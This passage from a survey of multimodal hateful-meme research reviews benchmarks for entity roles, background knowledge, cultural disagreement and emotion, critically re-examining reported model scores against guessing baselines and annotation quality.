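| DeBERTa-large (text only) | 23.7% | 50.9% | 52.1% | 89.5% | 54.0% |
| VisualBERT (text and image) | 10.0% | 50.8% | 38.4% | 88.2% | 46.9% |
| ViT (image only) | 0% | 40.6% | 1.6% | 87.8% | 32.5% |

VECTOR scored slightly below the winning ensemble but above the best single model from the competition, which reached 57.1%. Its lead over the text-only model comes entirely from heroes, since its gain on villains roughly cancels its loss on victims. Judging by the recall figures, the test set contains about 52 heroes, of which VECTOR found about 20 and the text-only model 11. A difference of nine heroes is weak evidence that VECTOR understands roles better.

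These differences barely show in accuracy. VECTOR classified 81.3% of entities correctly and the text-only model 81.8%, both only slightly above the 79% that would come from labelling every entity "other". The image-only systems were at or below that level, and none of them identified any hero correctly.

Models may also get some roles right because of who the entity is rather than how the meme portrays it. Trump, Joe Biden and Barack Obama are the most common entities in the politics memes, and Trump often appears as a villain. VECTOR found the right role every time for "America", "government" and Kamala Harris, but these entities are mostly "other" in both the training and test data. In one meme that accuses Trump and Jeffrey Epstein of abusing a 13-year-old girl, VECTOR labelled Trump a villain and the girl a victim, but labelled Epstein "other". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that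 models can become biased when a few entities dominate particular roles. To test whether a model can infer roles from the meme, the same person would need to appear often in several roles, so that the model could not rely on the name.

### Explaining a role

A model may label someone a villain without being able to explain why. To test this ability, *What Do You MEME?* (Sharma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) added written explanations to HVVMemes. The resulting dataset, ExHVV, covers 4,680 entities in about 3,000 memes and leaves out the "other" role. Two annotators wrote the explanations, which usually name the entity, say how the meme portrays it and give a reason. One reads, "The democratic party is portrayed as a victim of false allegations".

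In EXCLAIM, the task built on this dataset, a model receives the meme, the entity and the correct role, and must explain why the entity has that role. The first half of the explanatory sentence mostly repeats this input, so only the reason at the end shows whether the model has understood the meme.

That is also where the models struggled. One meme praises a politician, Hajia Farouq Sadiya, for distributing relief supplies. A model given only the image wrote that African American people were "portrayed as being oppressed", and one given both text and image wrote about Kamala Harris. LUMEN, the team's own system, wrote that Sadiya "is glorified for her efforts to protect". This sentence names the right person and uses a fitting verb, both of which follow from the prompt, but it doesn't mention the relief supplies. LUMEN scored best on measures of word overlap with the human explanations, which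 can reward a sentence like this one.

Sharma and colleagues also report that LUMEN predicted roles with up to 98% accuracy on the validation data. This figure is not comparable with VECTOR's results because one input to LUMEN's prediction comes from its explanation generator, whose prompt already contains the role.

An explanation in ExHVV gives the reason an entity is cast as hero, villain or victim. The task does not involve judging whether the meme is harmful, so even a perfect explanation would not explain toxicity.

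### New languages, few new results

In 2024, the CheckThat! lab ran the role task again with a new test set of 500 instances in Bulgarian, English and a mixture of Hindi and English. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 teams took part in the lab, but none entered this task. The organisers' text-only system, based on DeBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.58, which is about the same as the 2022 winner's score, although the test data differ.

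*Decoding Memes* (Sharma and Chakraborty, 2025) then tested a wider range of models, including text-only language models and VLMs that also saw the picture, on three sets of memes in English and mixed Hindi and English. Larger models such as DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5-VL did better, but models consistently had trouble identifying victims and handling mixed-language memes. Adding role definitions and structured instructions to the prompt helped only marginally. The HVVMemes annotators also agreed least on the victim role, so inconsistent labels may explain part of the difficulty.

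### IRON-Meme: nine roles instead of three

Hero, villain and victim are all moral roles, but many memes insult people in other ways. *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme in which two characters disagree about climate change. The denier asks seemingly logical questions about history, and the activist, drawn as a grey figure who cannot think for himself, gets angry because he has no answer. The meme presents the activist as stupid rather than wicked. In HVVMemes, an annotator would have to label him "villain" or "other", and neither would capture the insult.

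IRON-Meme therefore has nine roles on four scales:

| Scale | Favourable roles | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Hero, victim | Villain |
| Intellectual | Sage | Fool |
| Physical | Charmer | Monster |
| Power | Winner | Loser |

A victim is in a weak position but is portrayed sympathetically, unlike a loser. This distinction matters for toxicity because a meme about poor people may express sympathy or contempt for them.

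The benchmark contains 1,110 political memes based on 348 templates, familiar formats such as Batman slapping Robin. For each meme, annotators first chose one or more of 38 social identities, such as "women", "Democrat" or "climate activist". They then labelled the viewpoint on each identity as *ingroup* if the meme takes that identity's side or *outgroup* if it mocks, blames or opposes it. Finally, they assigned one or more roles. In the climate meme, the denier is an ingroup sage and the activist is an outgroup fool.

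The viewpoint label nearly separates attacks from mentions, but it does not cover neutral mentions, because models were told to pick only identities that the meme evaluates.

The list of identities also has no label for gay people themselves, and the instructions to the models map "gay" and "lesbian" to either "LGBTQ+ rights supporter" or "anti-LGBTQ+". The target of the 9/11 and Pride meme would therefore be labeled as supporters of LGBTQ+ rights. This would make an attack on people for their sexual orientation look the same as an attack on a political position, although only the first counts as hate speech under the Hateful Memes definition.

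### How far people agreed on the nine roles

Three students labelled every meme. Because each could choose several labels, Bollici and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two sets share by the number of different labels in both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one annotator calls Democrats villains and losers and another calls them only villains, the index is 0.5. Average agreement was 0.794 for viewpoint, 0.660 for identity and 0.532 for role. But viewpoint has only two options, so annotators agree on it by chance more often. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.694 for identity, 0.594 for viewpoint and 0.509 for role.

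The students labelled 1,410 memes, and the team kept only labels that at least two students had chosen. About a fifth of the memes had no such label, so the team removed them. The memes in the published benchmark are therefore somewhat clearer than political memes in general.

### How nine VLMs did

Bollici and colleagues tested nine VLMs zero-shot. They ran the three tasks in order and gave the models the correct answers to the earlier ones, so models assigning roles already had the correct identities and viewpoints. The table shows macro-F1 for the models and for a baseline that guesses each label as often as it occurs in the data.

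| Model | Identity | Viewpoint | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 52.0% | 93.2% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.8% | 92.6% | 57.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 38.6% | 79.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 43.4% | 77.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 36.4% | 77.1% | 41.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 13.1% | 77.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.4% | 72.8% | 23.5% |
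| Molmo-7B | 5.8% | 71.1% | 11.7% |
| Random guessing | 11.5% | 64.9% | 21.1% |

The two largest models clearly outperform the others. They can usually tell whose side a meme is on once they know which identities to consider, but they are much less reliable at judging how it portrays those identities. The smaller models' viewpoint scores are only 6 to 15 points above guessing. Molmo's very low scores are partly due to formatting, since the scoring program could not read more than half of its replies to the identity question.

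Giving a model the correct viewpoint makes the role task easier. If it is told that a meme opposes women, it can rule out most of the favourable roles before processing the image. A moderator's system would not have the correct answers. On a subset of 214 memes, Gemini had to build on its own answers instead, and its macro-F1 was 46.2% for identity, 78.9% for viewpoint and 51.0% for role. Its role score was 64.1% when it was given the correct answers on the full benchmark, but the subset differs from that benchmark, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much those answers helped.

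Five people without training in the scheme scored lower than Gemini on the same 214 memes, with 35.9%, 75.3% and 37.0%. This does not mean that Gemini reads memes better than people do, because the volunteers had to apply dozens of unfamiliar labels and often left a role blank. Gemini tended to assign too many roles. It found 72% of the correct assignments, averaged over the roles, but only 44% of the assignments it made were right.

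Gemini usually got the tone right but confused one unfavourable role with another. It often used a single label for all the unfavourable roles, although the paper gives that label as "villain" in one place and "fool" in another. As a group, the nine models did worse on rare roles, scoring 27.2% on heroes compared with 62.4% on villains. Frequency cannot be the only reason, because they also scored 33.8% on "loser", which is common.

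Errors about identity could be more serious. When the correct label was "women", the nine models together answered "misogynist/male supremacist" 190 times. They may have been labelling the meme's author instead of the people it portrays. An explanation based on that answer would correctly describe the meme as misogynistic but name the attacker as its subject.

### Knowing the template did not help

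When Bollici and colleagues added descriptions of meme templates from the website Know Your Meme to Gemini's prompt, the model's macro-F1 for assigning roles fell from 65.2% to 61.9%. They had expected the descriptions to help because some templates tend to carry particular roles. For example, "This Is Fine", which shows a dog sitting calmly in a burning room, almost always casts someone as a fool.

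Their examples suggest that Gemini followed the template's description instead of the meme. In one meme that uses the Batman template, a climate activist corrects someone's mistake about ocean currents, and the annotators labelled the activist a sage. Gemini gave the same label without the description, but answered "fool" and "loser" when told that the template shows Batman slapping Robin. Another template features a woman who gives sexual advice. Given that description, Gemini labelled women as sages in a meme that demeans them.

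This is evidence against adding such descriptions to the prompt, but weaker evidence that template knowledge is useless. Gemini may have already learned many of these templates, so the comparison does not show how it would perform without that knowledge. The team also notes that the descriptions focus more on a template's origin than on how people use it.

### The source can give away the role

In IRON-Meme, women are most often cast as losers (45.5% of their role labels) and men as victims (35.4%). These figures can't be generalized to all memes. Bollici and colleagues report that 89% of the labels for women come from the misogyny dataset MAMI, as do 136 of the 140 cases in which a meme casts women as losers. In memes from r/TrollXChromosomes, a feminist forum on Reddit, women are victims in 79% of cases and never losers.

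The climate memes have a similar bias. Almost all come from sources that favour climate action, which cast activists as sages and their opponents as fools or villains.

This affects the test scores as well as the statistics about memes. The models had no training on IRON-Meme, so they could not learn its biases from it, but a model that labels memes about women as hostile by default would often be right. Women appear as an identity about 290 times in the benchmark, and only around 30 of those cases come from outside MAMI, so the benchmark has few memes about women that such a model would get wrong.

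## Do models have the background knowledge that a meme assumes?

Someone who had never heard of Pride Month or the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not understand the 9/11 and Pride meme, because it explains neither. Memes can assume several kinds of background knowledge, and a model may have one kind without another:

- **Recognising a person.** Park, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *MemeInterpret*, discuss a meme that depends on knowing who the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer was.
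- **Knowing an event.** A Bengali meme in Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaMemeEvidence*, has the caption "But you are my opposing candidate". It refers to Bangladesh's 2024 election, when, by their account, the Awami League chose candidates from its own ranks and from rival parties to make the contest look democratic.
- **Knowing a stereotype.** Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KID*, describe a meme that calls a kitchen the "natural habitat" of the smiling women in it. The insult relies on the idea that women belong there.
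- **Knowing a template's usual use.** The "This Is Fine" dog, for instance, usually marks someone as a fool.
- **Knowing a culture's codes.** The Chinese phrase "sha diao" literally means "sand sculpture", but it sounds like a vulgar insult and people often use it as one.

Few benchmarks test these kinds of knowledge separately. In MemeInterpret, a model has to write out the background knowledge a viewer needs. This could be any of the five kinds, but the model gets one set of scores for all of them. BanglaMemeEvidence mostly covers politics, sport, entertainment and other topics that a reference document can explain. M-QUEST also has questions about background knowledge. For templates and cultural codes, researchers have mostly given the knowledge to a model and measured whether its answers improved.

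### Supplying knowledge is not testing it

Two systems from 2021 use background knowledge, but their evaluations don't test for it. One, by Bhowmick, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), classifies derogatory social media posts about people it recognises. Its score measures how often it classifies posts correctly, not whether it has the background knowledge that explains why a remark about a particular politician or actor is insulting.

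The other system, from *KnowMeme* (Shang, Youn and colleagues, 2021), builds a graph that links the people and things in a meme to related facts. A neural network uses the graph to help decide whether the meme is offensive. Here too, only the verdict is scored. Li and colleagues point out that such systems rely on stored collections of facts, which have gaps and are updated slowly, while memes change quickly.

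### Choosing the sentences that explain a meme

*MEMEX* (Sharma, Ramaneswaran and colleagues, 2023) introduced an evidence test, in which a system receives a meme and a related document and must select the sentences that give the meme's background. The corpus has about 3,400 memes, and the paper's own system, MIME, beat the best alternative by about 4 F1 points.

In July 2026, Faria and colleagues published a Bengali version with 2,917 memes. Six students searched Bangla Wikipedia, newspapers, forums and other sites for sentences that explain each meme. Each meme has one such sentence, which annotators graded as not relevant, partially relevant or relevant. Their agreement was very high for memes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87.

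A system therefore grades one sentence per meme rather than choosing among several. It also receives the picture, the meme's text and a short description of the context. The best system reached an F1 of 0.74 and an accuracy of 74% on 292 test memes, while answering "relevant" every time would be 36% accurate. The runner-up had an F1 of 0.73, a gap too small to mean much on a test of this size.

These tests supply background information, so a system doesn't need to have it already. A system with no knowledge of the 2024 election could still match a sentence about opposing candidates to a meme about an opposing candidate. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes chooses the wrong evidence because of overlapping words. The description of the context makes the task easier still by supplying part of what a viewer would need to know. All the systems in their comparison use both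 text and image, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

The Bengali systems are also classifiers built from separate text and image models, so their scores are weak evidence of how much background knowledge a current VLM has. The task doesn't involve toxicity either. For example, one of the memes shows Bangladeshi cricketers pleased to have window seats on a plane.

*MemeMQA* (Agarwal, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses questions instead of documents. It has 1,880 questions, each with an answer and an explanation, about 1,122 memes. The questions build on the entity roles in ExHVV, so a model must identify, for example, whom a meme vilifies. This usually requires some knowledge of the people involved. A model could answer wrongly because it fails to recognise a politician, lacks information about a scandal or misinterprets the joke, and the score does not distinguish these causes.

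### Writing the knowledge out

Park and colleagues test knowledge more directly. For each of 6,810 memes from Hateful Memes, they had people write a description that combines the picture and the text, the background knowledge a viewer needs, and a caption that states what the meme means.

One example shows a stunned old man in a hat that reads "VIETNAM VETERAN". In the text, the meme's author puts a bag of popcorn in the microwave, and the picture shows the reaction of everyone else at the senior centre. To understand the meme, a reader needs to know that the Vietnam War traumatised many American soldiers, that they are now old, and that popping corn can remind them of gunfire. The caption describes the meme as maliciously mocking the veterans' trauma.

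People don't always agree on what a viewer needs to know. For 38% of the memes, a second group of annotators changed the background knowledge that the first group had written. They disagreed with its content in half of those cases and thought it was incomplete or too long in the rest.

Park and colleagues then had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM, write the background knowledge. Human raters scored its output for 250 test memes on a scale of 1 to 5. Without training on the task, the model scored 2.13 for relevance and 2.08 for sufficiency (whether the information would let someone from another culture understand the meme). Training raised these scores to 3.57 and 3.46. The model is weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do much better.

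A bad score doesn't always mean that a model lacks background knowledge. For the Dahmer meme, the trained model wrote about a "Frey Dammer", who has nothing to do with the meme. Park and colleagues suggest that it had trouble reading the text in the image. The model may still have had knowledge about Jeffrey Dahmer.

They also measured whether background knowledge helps a model state what a meme means. The table shows human raters' scores, out of 5, for the correctness of LLaVA's captions when the trained model received different information along with the meme.

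| Added information | Correctness |
|---|---|
| None | 2.37 |
| Description written by people | 2.68 |
| Background knowledge written by people | 2.92 |
| Both, written by people | 3.54 |
| Both, written by LLaVA | 1.95 |

Good background knowledge improved the captions, especially when the model also had a good description of the meme. Adding LLaVA's own descriptions and knowledge made the captions worse. However, when Park and colleagues trained a single model to write the description, the knowledge and the caption together, its captions scored 2.90. This model received only the meme, so the background knowledge it wrote had to come from what it had learned before or during that training. The simpler captioning model may therefore have had useful knowledge that it did not apply.

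The effect on verdicts is harder to judge. LLaVA classified 78.6% of the test memes correctly when given all three human-written texts and 66.2% when given its own versions. But the human captions can reveal the answer, as the word "maliciously" does in the popcorn example. With only the human caption, accuracy was 77.1%, so the description and background knowledge added 1.5 points.

A model can have all the relevant facts and still fail to explain how they make a meme hateful. Human raters gave LLaVA's explanations 2.53 out of 5 for correctness when it had the human-written texts, only slightly higher than the 2.30 they gave when it had its own.

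### What a gain from added knowledge means

Researchers often use an *ablation* to measure how much background knowledge helps a model. They run a system with and without one part, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. If accuracy is 70% without background facts and 80% with them, the facts added 10 points for that system on that test.

The gain suggests that the model either lacked the facts or had them and failed to use them. The ablation alone can't show which, but asking the model about each fact without showing it the meme could. If it can explain what Pride Month is but only understands the Pride meme after a reminder, the problem is failing to use the fact rather than not knowing it. The gain may instead come from a hint about the verdict in the added text.

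KID shows all three difficulties. Gemini 2.5 Flash describes each meme and inserts a background fact directly after mentioning the person or thing it concerns. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on memes with these descriptions, then classifies the meme. Li and colleagues varied the number of facts, and the table shows the resulting accuracy. The system with no facts still gets a description of the meme.

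| Test | No facts | Two facts | Five facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, hateful or not | 83.4% | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| MAMI, misogynous or not | 79.7% | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| ToxiCN_MM (Chinese), harmful or not | 85.7% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| BanglaAbuseMeme (Bengali), abusive or not | 76.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| HarMeme, type of target | 66.9% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

The gain is largest on the Bengali memes, plausibly because of missing knowledge. One of them mocks "Ghotis", a colloquial name for people from West Bengal, for still giving missed calls even though they use Jio. A viewer has to know that Jio is a phone company famous for free calls, that people ring and hang up to avoid paying for a call, and the regional stereotype that Ghotis are stingy. A small model may well not know all this.

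Another experiment suggests that performance also depends on how well a model uses the facts it has. When Li and colleagues moved the same facts from the middle of the description to a glossary at the end, macro-F1 fell by 2.7 to 3.6 points on the four more detailed tasks, such as identifying the target or the type of misogyny. The model had the same information either way, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop.

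Some of the "facts" are also close to verdicts. For the kitchen meme, the added text says that "natural habitat" is a dehumanising metaphor and that the meme activates a stereotype, so a model that reads it receives much of the explanation along with the background. Yet Gemini's own zero-shot verdicts on MAMI were only 60.6% accurate, well below those of the trained system that used its notes. Gemini could evidently write useful background for many memes without reaching the same verdict as MAMI's annotators, perhaps because it used a different threshold for misogyny.

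The size of the gain on HarMeme is uncertain. In the ablation, the model classified 12 more of the 124 test memes correctly when given two facts. In the paper's main results, the same kind of comparison gives 79.2% without facts and 80.7% with them, a difference of two memes. The table only loosely supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that two facts are best and that more add noise, since five facts did slightly better than two on MAMI and the Chinese memes.

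### Teaching the knowledge before the verdict

Xu and colleagues add background knowledge during training instead of at test time. For each training meme in Hateful Memes, GPT-4o writes one or two search queries, retrieves text from Wikipedia, and explains what the meme's text and picture each convey and how they work together. A VLM first learns to write these explanations, then learns to give only a verdict, and finally is trained further on memes it was unsure about. At test time it receives only the meme. The table shows accuracy on Hateful Memes.

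| Training stages | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Knowledge, then verdicts | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Verdicts, then uncertain cases | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| All three | 80.2% | 83.5% |

The knowledge stage adds about 4 points to the smaller model's score, with or without the third stage. For the larger model, it adds 6.3 points without the third stage but only 3.1 with it, so the two stages partly correct the same weakness.

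These gains may not come from background knowledge. GPT-4o had the correct verdict and target when it wrote each explanation, and the VLM was trained to output all three. The first stage therefore taught the VLM what each meme means and whom it attacks, as well as facts from Wikipedia. Isolating the effect of those facts would require a comparison model whose first stage included the same verdicts and targets but no background knowledge.

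The explanations helped the 7B model only when it learned them before the verdicts. Like the smaller model, it did worse when it learned to give both together (72.0%) than when it learned to give verdicts alone.

The model still made some errors after all three stages. One meme it got wrong shows people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen and says they are making "vegetable soup", using "vegetable" as an insult. Xu and colleagues attribute the error to the model's failure to recognise the disability in the picture. If they are right, teaching the model the slang meaning of "vegetable" would not have helped.

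Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt*, report another gain from added knowledge. Their system looks up symbols and phrases in ConceptNet, Wikidata and Hatebase, a database of hate-speech terms. In one example, a meme of Pepe the Frog with the words "Welcome to our neighborhood" seems friendly to anyone who doesn't know that the far right adopted the frog as a symbol. Removing the lookup lowered scores by about 7 points on average across eight VLMs.

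That number may be unreliable. The paper calls it an F1 score, but the full system's scores match the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper, and a more detailed table gives much lower scores for what should be the same system. Part of any gain may also come from the Hatebase match itself, which is a strong hint that a meme is hateful.

### Template descriptions

There is less evidence that a description of a meme's template helps. In *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes*, Deng, Belongie and Christensen (2025) collected about 33,000 memes based on 50 templates and had GPT-4o annotate them. To choose an annotation method, they showed people answers from three models, generated with and without template descriptions from Know Your Meme in the prompt. GPT-4o's answers received 49 votes with the descriptions and 34 without, and they conclude that the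 descriptions are useful.

But the survey used only five memes, and the votes covered five tasks. When the task was to state what the meme means, GPT-4o received eight votes with the descriptions and eight without. More than half of its overall lead came from reading the text in the image, which should hardly depend on knowing the template. This fits the IRON-Meme result that template descriptions did not help Gemini assign roles.

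### Whose knowledge, and whose verdict?

The tests so far treat one set of answers as correct. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) compares how people from different cultures judge the same memes. It has 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, with labels from annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Because the memes are the same in every language, differences between countries' labels can't come from one country's set having more offensive memes.

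On average, the labels from two countries matched for 74% of the memes. The United States and India matched least often, at 67%, so their labels differed on about 100 of the 300 memes. That would be a kappa of only 0.34 if each country's labels had marked half the memes as hateful. Agreement was lower between countries than between randomly mixed groups of annotators, which suggests that culture accounts for part of the disagreement.

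Bui and colleagues then tested five VLMs zero-shot. The models' answers matched the American annotators' labels more closely than the labels from other countries, even when both the meme and the prompt were in another country's main language. So translating a prompt into Hindi does not make a model label memes as Indian annotators do.

A lack of knowledge is only one possible explanation for this. A model might not know what a symbol means in India, or it might know and still apply an American idea of what counts as hateful. Adding facts could correct only the first problem. Two annotators may likewise disagree because one missed a reference, or because both understood it and differ on whether it is acceptable.

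Some memes have no single correct explanation of why they are toxic. If most American annotators call a meme hateful and most Indian annotators do not, an explanation of its hatefulness can match only one group's view. MemeInterpret has this limitation because its memes come from American social media and native English speakers wrote the original annotations. Park and colleagues don't expect it to generalise to other cultures.

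Annotators are less likely to disagree about facts. People in Kolkata and Dhaka may disagree about whether the Ghoti meme is abusive or just teasing, but they can agree on what "Ghoti" means and what Jio is known for. A benchmark could score a model's knowledge of such facts against one answer, and record separately whether each group of annotators finds the meme abusive and why.

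## Do models read the emotion in a meme, and does it explain toxicity?

A meme can involve the feelings of several people at once. De Giorgis and colleagues mention the emotions a meme shows and those it evokes in the observer. A meme's author can also express an emotion that appears nowhere in the picture. The meme about the Vietnam veteran and the microwave popcorn involves all three, and on a plain reading each is a different emotion.

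| Kind of emotion | In the popcorn meme | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in the image | Shock on the old man's face | Look at faces and gestures |
| Expressed by the author | Malicious amusement at veterans' trauma | Work out what the author means |
| Provoked in a viewer | Laughter, pity or anger, depending on the viewer | Ask viewers |

A model that answers "shock" has read the face correctly, but the author's mockery is what makes the meme toxic. In the 9/11 and Pride meme, the picture gives almost no clue to the author's contempt.

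Knowing which emotion a meme expresses does little to explain why it is toxic unless we also know the emotion's target. The label "contempt" fits both a misogynous meme that expresses contempt for women and a feminist meme that expresses contempt for men who demean women.

### What Memotion calls emotion

Much of the research on emotion in memes uses Memotion, a dataset that Sharma, Bhageria and colleagues released for a competition (*SemEval-2020 Task 8*, 2020). They searched Google Images for memes on 52 popular subjects, such as Trump, Hillary and the Minions. Five crowd workers labelled each meme, and the majority label became the reference answer. The final dataset has 9,871 memes, with labels for overall sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and for four "emotions": humour, sarcasm, offensiveness and motivation. The first three each have four levels of intensity, and motivation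 is a yes-or-no label.

None of these four is an emotion like anger or fear. Sarcasm is a way of saying something, and humour and motivation are closer to effects on a viewer. "Offensive" is nearly a toxicity verdict, so using Memotion's emotion labels to explain why a meme is toxic would be circular. One of the paper's examples shows a woman in a hijab at airport security who produces an "Uno reverse card", which reverses the direction of play in the card game. Sharma and colleagues call the meme offensive and sarcastic, but their explanation relies on a prejudice about her religion and the idea of her searching the guard.

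*Memotion 2* (Ramamoorthy, Gunti and colleagues, 2022) labelled another 10,000 memes in the same way, with three workers per meme. The workers were asked what sentiment the meme's creator had intended, but gave their own opinions on humour, sarcasm, offensiveness and motivation. In one example, the creator seems to want to stand where a falling Chinese rocket will land. The workers labelled the sentiment negative, although a viewer might well laugh. *Memotion 3* (2023) extends the scheme to 10,000 memes that mix Hindi and English.

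Neither of the first two papers reports inter-annotator agreement. Both acknowledge that people react to memes differently, so they use a majority vote to give each meme one label, which hides how many workers disagreed. If three workers each choose a different one of the four intensity levels, there is no majority.

The published label counts for the first Memotion dataset also give reason for doubt. Readers can use them to calculate how often memes with a given label are also labelled offensive.

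| Memes in Memotion 1 | Share labelled offensive |
|---|---|
| All | 64% |
| Negative sentiment | 77% |
| Positive sentiment | 65% |
| Sarcastic | 74% |
| Not sarcastic | 26% |
| Motivational | 83% |
| Not motivational | 50% |

Sentiment is a poor guide to offensiveness here. Of the offensive memes, 56% have a positive sentiment label and only 13% have a negative one. This makes sense if workers were judging the tone of the joke, which can be cheerful even when the joke is insulting.

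The frequent overlap between motivational and offensive memes is much stranger, and Sharma and colleagues note it but don't explain it. Some annotators may have chosen at least a mild level for every label, which would make all four labels correlate. If so, part of the strong link between sarcasm and offensiveness may also come from this habit.

### The first scores were close to guessing

The best macro-F1 scores in the 2020 competition look low, but they are even weaker than they look. Suppose a system ignores the meme and assigns each class at random, as often as it really occurs. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the memes, the system will on average be right about a share $p_c^2$ of them when it answers $c$. It will wrongly put a share $p_c(1-p_c)$ in the class and miss an equal share. Its F1 for the class is then about

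$$F1_c = \frac{2p_c^2}{2p_c^2 + 2p_c(1-p_c)} = p_c$$

The shares of all $C$ classes add up to 1, so the macro-F1 is about $1/C$, no matter how uneven the classes are. That is 33.3% for three sentiment classes and 50% for a yes-or-no label.

| Task in Memotion 1 | Random guessing | Organisers' baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 33.3% | 21.8% | 35.5% |
| Which of the four "emotions" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
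| Intensity of each | 31.3% | 30.1% | 32.2% |

The winning systems in the 2020 competition were at most about two points better than guessing. In *Exercise?*, Pramanick, Akhtar and Chakraborty (2021) reported gains of 0.5 to 2.2 points over the competition systems, using a system that links each piece of text to the part of the image where it appears. They point out that memes with the same image can have very different labels. In one pair from Memotion, the first meme is negative, humorous, sarcastic and offensive, while the second is neutral and not humorous, sarcastic or offensive. Recognising the emotion shown in the image could not distinguish the two memes.

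Scores on Memotion 2 look much better, mostly because of a different measure. Ramamoorthy and colleagues used *weighted F1*, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size, so a rare class hardly counts. Their image-and-text baseline reached 95.95% on motivation. *BLUE at Memotion 2.0 2022* (2022), by a team in the follow-up competition, lists 1,480 of the 1,500 test memes as not motivational. A system that always answered "not motivational" would get a weighted F1 of 98.0% on that set, but a macro-F1 of just under 50%.

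### Current models on the same labels

We can learn little about VLMs from these old results, but researchers have since tested VLMs on the same memes. *MM-Soc* (2024), a benchmark of social media tasks for VLMs, includes Memotion. *On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification* (Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) tests four open VLMs on Memotion, varying whether the prompt includes worked examples and whether it asks for step-by-step reasoning.

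They also had the VLMs write interpretations of the memes and trained smaller text-only language models to classify those interpretations. The table gives the best weighted F1 for each method and for the best earlier systems that Gavit and colleagues list. The guessing column gives the weighted F1 from random guessing in proportion to Memotion's label counts, which is about $\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of memes with label $c$.

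| Label | Guessing | Best prompted VLM | Text model trained on VLM interpretations | Earlier specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 28% | 31.3% | 38.5% | 49.1% |
| Sarcasm | 34% | 33.0% | 35.6% | 32.9% |
| Offensiveness | 32% | 29.4% | 35.6% | 34.4% |
| Sentiment | 43% | 44.7% | 48.3% | 38.3% |
| Motivation | 51% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

The guessing figures are approximate because the test memes may have a slightly different mix of labels. They also assume the competition's scales, which have four levels each for humour, sarcasm and offensiveness. If Gavit and colleagues used yes-or-no labels instead, guessing would score even higher, over 50% for each.

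The prompted VLMs therefore did about as well as guessing on sarcasm and offensiveness, even though the table shows the best of twelve model and prompt combinations. The text models did somewhat better, but they were trained on Memotion's labels, so some of their advantage may come from learning which labels are common.

Small changes to the prompt had large and inconsistent effects. Adding worked examples raised LLaVA's score on sarcasm from 13.8% to 33.0% but lowered Qwen's from 14.8% to 10.2%. The examples may have changed which level of sarcasm each model tended to choose without changing how it interpreted the memes.

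The same methods worked much better for detecting misogyny. The best prompted VLM reached 77.7% on MAMI's yes-or-no label, so these models could understand memes to some extent. Gavit and colleagues attribute the difference to explicit cues, which are common in misogynous memes, whereas sarcasm and offensiveness are often implicit. In their error analysis, models relied on surface features and missed visual irony. Noisy labels are another likely cause, since it is unclear how much Memotion's annotators agreed.

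Gavit and colleagues did not test closed models, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But Memotion scores mostly measure how well a model predicts crowd workers' ratings of humour and offence, so a higher score would not show whether the model can tell the meme author's contempt from a character's shock.

### Datasets with named emotions

Some datasets label particular emotions. Sharma, Ramaneswaran and colleagues (2024) introduced MOOD, which covers six emotions, in *Emotion-Aware Multimodal Fusion for Meme Emotion Detection*. They wrote that existing approaches did not yet model the emotions in memes effectively. AHA-Memes also labels emotions, but these are silver labels.

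EmoffMeme, a collection of Hindi memes from 2023, has labels for offensiveness and emotion. Its annotators had to set aside their own beliefs and judge what the person posting the meme wanted to convey, so its labels are closer to expressed emotion than Memotion's, which partly record viewers' opinions. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even if both papers call the task "emotion".

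MET-Meme, from 2022, is known mainly for its metaphors, although De Giorgis and colleagues list it as covering emotion too. Recent VLM results on its memes concern metaphor. In *MetaGPT*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight open VLMs whether each meme contains a metaphor. The best reached a weighted F1 of 68.5%, compared with 87.3% for a model they trained for the task. Recognising a metaphor is a separate ability from understanding what an author feels, though it may help a model do so.

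The emotion questions in M-QUEST come closer to testing emotion as a reason for toxicity. De Giorgis and colleagues define emotion broadly, to include facial expressions, gestures, emotional words and named feelings, so a question can be about either the shown or the expressed emotion. A VLM wrote the questions, and human judges accepted 30 of the 50 emotion questions they checked. With only 30 questions, each answer changes a model's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

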